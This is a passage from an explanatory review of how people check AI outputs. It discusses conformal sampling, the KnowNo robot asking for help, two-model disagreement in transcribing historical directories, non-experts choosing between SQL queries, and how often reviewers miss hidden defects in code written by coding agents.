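| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 79% | 87% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 76% | 82% | 31% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 58% | 76% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 55% | 64% | 18% |

For Opus 5.5, a second attempt adds 10 points and the next six add only 8 more. Astra and Sol are equally accurate with one attempt, but with eight attempts, a reviewer who always recognized a correct answer would gain 32 points with Astra and 20 with Sol.

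It also takes fewer reviewer errors to cancel the gain when the model is strong. If a reviewer picked from eight Opus 5.5 attempts and chose wrongly in 21% of the cases where at least one was right, the result would be no better than a single attempt. For Astra, the same would be true at an error rate of 42%.

These figures cover all tasks, but a deferring system would need to measure the gap on the tasks it defers. That gap can be large even for a very accurate model. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) tested Astra four times on each of 262 reverse-engineering tasks, which involve working out how compiled software behaves. Astra succeeded every time on 191 tasks, never on two, and sometimes on the other 69. Its success rate was about 88% with one attempt and 99% with a perfect choice among four. The whole gain came from the 69 tasks with mixed results.

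On long programming projects, more attempts help less with the hardest tasks. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on 69 projects, each with 5 to 15 steps that build on the model's own earlier code. Opus 5.5 completed 18.5% of projects per attempt and 31.9% within four attempts. On 38 of the projects, every model failed, so a list of attempts would not have contained a fully correct one. For the rest, the benchmark's hidden tests identify the successful attempt, but a reviewer without those tests would have to compare several large bodies of code.

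### Sampling until the list is probably good enough

A fixed number of samples is wasteful for easy requests and may be too small for hard ones. Quach and colleagues' method, conformal language modelling, decides when to stop:

1. Generate an output.
2. Discard it if the model gives it too low a probability or if it is too similar to one already on the list. Otherwise, add it.
3. Estimate how likely the list is to contain an acceptable answer. Stop if this estimate is high enough or if the model has generated 20 outputs. Otherwise, return to step 1.

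The method needs three cut-offs, for quality, similarity and confidence in the list. It sets them using calibration prompts and a rule for judging which answers are acceptable. Suppose the list may lack an acceptable answer for at most 20% of prompts. A combination of cut-offs chosen in advance then passes the test if it fails on at most 13 of 100 calibration prompts, because a combination with a true failure rate of 20% would do that well less than 5% of the time.

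Testing many combinations makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck. The method therefore uses part of the data to find promising combinations and tests them in order on the rest. This gives a guarantee similar to that of ordinary conformal prediction. With 95% confidence in the calibration, at most the chosen share of new lists will lack an acceptable answer.

Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions. The average rate of missing answers never exceeded the limit. On trivia, using the model's probabilities to decide when to stop produced lists less than half as long, on average, as generating a fixed number of answers. For the longer texts, the two approaches produced lists of similar length.

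The value of the guarantee depends on how an acceptable answer is defined. A news summary counted as acceptable if its word overlap with a human summary reached 0.35, so a summary with a false statement could pass. The models were weak by current standards, but the method does not depend on a particular model. If a model rarely produces an acceptable answer within 20 attempts, no cut-offs will meet a strict limit, and the system has to decline.

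Long outputs often mix right and wrong statements. Quach and colleagues therefore added a way to mark individual sentences that are likely to be correct, with a separate guarantee. A reviewer could then concentrate on the unmarked sentences. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) extends the approach with scores for the individual claims in each output.

### A robot that asks for help

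KnowNo, a 2023 system by Ren and colleagues, uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person what to do. If someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, the robot should ask which one they mean.

KnowNo turns the open-ended problem of choosing a robot's next action into a multiple-choice question. A language model suggests four actions, labelled A to D, and the system adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each letter a probability. Comparing letters avoids a bias against longer descriptions, whose probabilities are lower because they contain more words. The system keeps the letters whose probabilities are above a cut-off set by conformal prediction. The robot acts if only one letter remains and asks a person for help if there are several.

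Many tasks take several steps, and each step adds a chance of error. Three independent steps that each succeed 90% of the time will all succeed only 73% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole tasks instead of single steps. They give each calibration task the lowest score that the right action received at any step, then set the cut-off low enough to keep the right action at every step in most tasks.

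| Task | Success without help | Success with help | How often the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food on a table | 38% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of tasks |
| Moving or throwing away objects in a kitchen | 51% | 76% | 67% of tasks |

In the kitchen, the robot asked for help about 2.7 times for each failure avoided. A simpler method, which adds options until their probabilities reach a set total, had almost the same success rate but asked for help in 81% of tasks. These results used PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. A current model would probably need less help unless the instruction was ambiguous. Later work, such as *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024), extends the approach to several robots.

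The guarantee assumes a reviewer who makes no mistakes. For the sorting task, Ren and colleagues simulated a person with fixed food preferences. The guarantee also covers only the plan. In the kitchen, the plan was right in 87% of tasks, but the robot completed only 76% of tasks because it could not always carry out the plan.

When none of the options is right, KnowNo is safer than a strict interface because the person is supposed to stop the robot, so the task fails without a wrong action. But this works only if the person notices, and people in the face-search experiments often picked a wrong candidate when the right one was missing.

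### When two models disagree

Disagreement between models can also decide which cases go to a person. *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) uses this method to extract doctors' names, addresses and consulting hours from French directories printed between 1887 and 1906. Two models read each page, and the system accepts the fields they agree on. When they disagree on a field, a person sees the page and both readings, with the differing characters highlighted. A second pair of models and another reviewer repeat the process, and a final reviewer settles any differences between the two results.

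On a test page with 380 fields, the final word error rate was 0.3%. In a larger collection of 13,595 fields, each pair of models agreed on more than 85% after Yi removed columns on which the models often disagreed. Before the removal, the pairs agreed on about 80% and 75% of fields.

Yi argues that silent errors should be rare because two models are unlikely to make the same mistake. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both are wrong is the product of their error rates. For the first pair, this is 0.087 × 0.044, or about 0.004, so Yi concludes that fewer than 1 in 250 accepted fields should be wrong.

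The figures in this calculation are word error rates, but the system accepts whole fields, which can contain several words. Two models can disagree on a field only if at least one is wrong, so the disagreement rate can't be higher than the sum of their field error rates. The models disagreed on 18.4% of fields, but the word error rates of 8.7% and 4.4% add up to 13.1%, so the field error rates must together be higher. Raising both figures in proportion until they add up to 18.4% gives a product of about 0.75%. That is about 0.9% of the fields on which the models agreed, more than twice Yi's bound.

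The assumption of independence also failed on the test page. A hyphen split the name Taibout at the end of a line, and three of the four models read it as "Taitbout". The first pair agreed on this reading, so nobody checked it. The second pair disagreed, but the reviewer also chose "Taitbout", so the error remained. The other remaining error was in "Douvillé", where three models missed the faint accent and the fourth missed the whole entry.

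For the complete system, Yi multiplies the bounds for the two pairs. This predicts about 0.014 wrong fields on the page, but the final version had two. People contributed to both errors, whereas the formula assumes they correct every disagreement. Even with perfect reviewers, if 1% of fields were printed so badly that every model misread them in the same way, at least 1% of all fields would be silent errors.

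Yi also had a person check 60 of the accepted fields in the larger collection, and all 60 were correct. By the rule of three, this shows only that the error rate is probably below 5%. Supporting the claimed error rate of 1 in 250 would require checking about 750 fields and finding no errors.

### Can people choose between programs?

People who can't read code need another way to choose. *Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts* tested 35 people recruited online. Each person saw 20 questions, with seven candidate queries per question. Each query came with an English description and highlights on the table cells it used. People could also answer "None".

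The model's top query was right for 37.1% of questions. The list contained a right query for 56% of questions, and people chose one for 44.6%, so they missed it on about 20% of the lists that included one. The paper's figures imply that they rejected about 77% of the lists with no right query, compared with 64% in Naser and colleagues' face-search test. They may have found it easier to compare a description with a question than to compare two faces.

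The highlights also saved time. In a comparison of 20 people, those who saw both highlights and descriptions answered 20 questions in 16 minutes on average, while those who saw only descriptions took 25 minutes. Accuracy was the same.

The researchers also tried using the model's top query whenever a person answered "None", which raised accuracy to 48.7%. But whenever "None" was the right response, this rule returned a wrong query. An application that can't tolerate wrong queries would do better to send the questions answered "None" to an expert.

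Zhong and colleagues asked people to choose between the outputs of programs instead of the programs themselves. In one of their examples, the task is to find the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A faulty program finds the first names of cat owners and dog owners and returns the names that appear in both groups. If Alice Jones has a dog and Alice Smith has a cat, it returns "Alice", although neither student has both. Someone who sees a tiny database with these two students can reject that output without understanding the code.

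Their system searches for small databases on which the likeliest programs give different outputs. It treats each human choice as evidence, because people make mistakes. At first, it assumes that people know the answer 70% of the time and otherwise guess. If two programs have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and their outputs are the only choices, a person should choose the right one 85% of the time. If the person chooses the second program's output, its probability becomes

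0.4 × 0.85 / (0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.15) = 0.79

Eleven students with no SQL experience tested the system on 240 questions. Their individual choices were right 72% of the time. Combining the choices of about 2.5 people per question identified the right program for 75% of questions, compared with 59% for the model's top guess. The candidates included a right program for 88% of questions, so the combined choices gained 16 of a possible 29 percentage points over the model's top guess. The database experts who wrote the original answers had also got 75% of these questions right. The researchers used the same interface to establish the correct answers, which may have favoured their method slightly.

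Seeing more programs is less useful when all of them need repair. In *Better Together?* (2022), 32 software engineers translated code from Java to Python with either one AI translation or five. The number of translations had no significant effect on the error rate, but engineers with five rated the mental demand at 14.1 out of 20, compared with 10.4 for those with one. They were also more frustrated, and nine of the 16 said they were given too many. Even the best translation got only two thirds of its methods right, so the engineers had to fix code as well as choose it. Current models would usually leave less to fix.

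### Why long outputs are hard to check

The time needed to review each candidate, *g* in the earlier formula for review time, is much larger for programs than for labels. A reviewer can often recognise a familiar object as soon as they see its label, but a program may look right and fail only on an unusual input that the reviewer has to think of first.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), the coding-agent study mentioned earlier, measured how well people find such faults. Its 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, but they fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

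Most people did check the code. The table shows how far they got.

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test. In one task, the billing code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

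Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not, or almost 20 minutes of work for each defect fixed. Every task had a defect, whereas in a real queue people would also spend time on correct code. The tasks were also short, and success varied from 8% to 75% between them, so these figures are not a general estimate of *s*. After participants saw the results of their first three tasks, the share of defects fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may also have helped.

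Professional developers also find agent-written code hard to review. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu found in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) that some developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. Developers who did this would have missed all of the hidden defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' study.

When an agent takes a long series of actions, the error that causes a failure can occur long before the failure is visible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* analyses 95 failed runs, using a language model to read each record. The first error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the task failed. A reviewer who sees only the final result may miss that evidence, but reading the whole record gives them much more to check.

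Zhong and colleagues' approach could make some of this work easier. If two candidate programs give different outputs for the same input, the system can show the reviewer that input, so the reviewer doesn't have to invent a test. But if both programs ignore refunds, they will produce the same bills and the reviewer will see no sign of the error.
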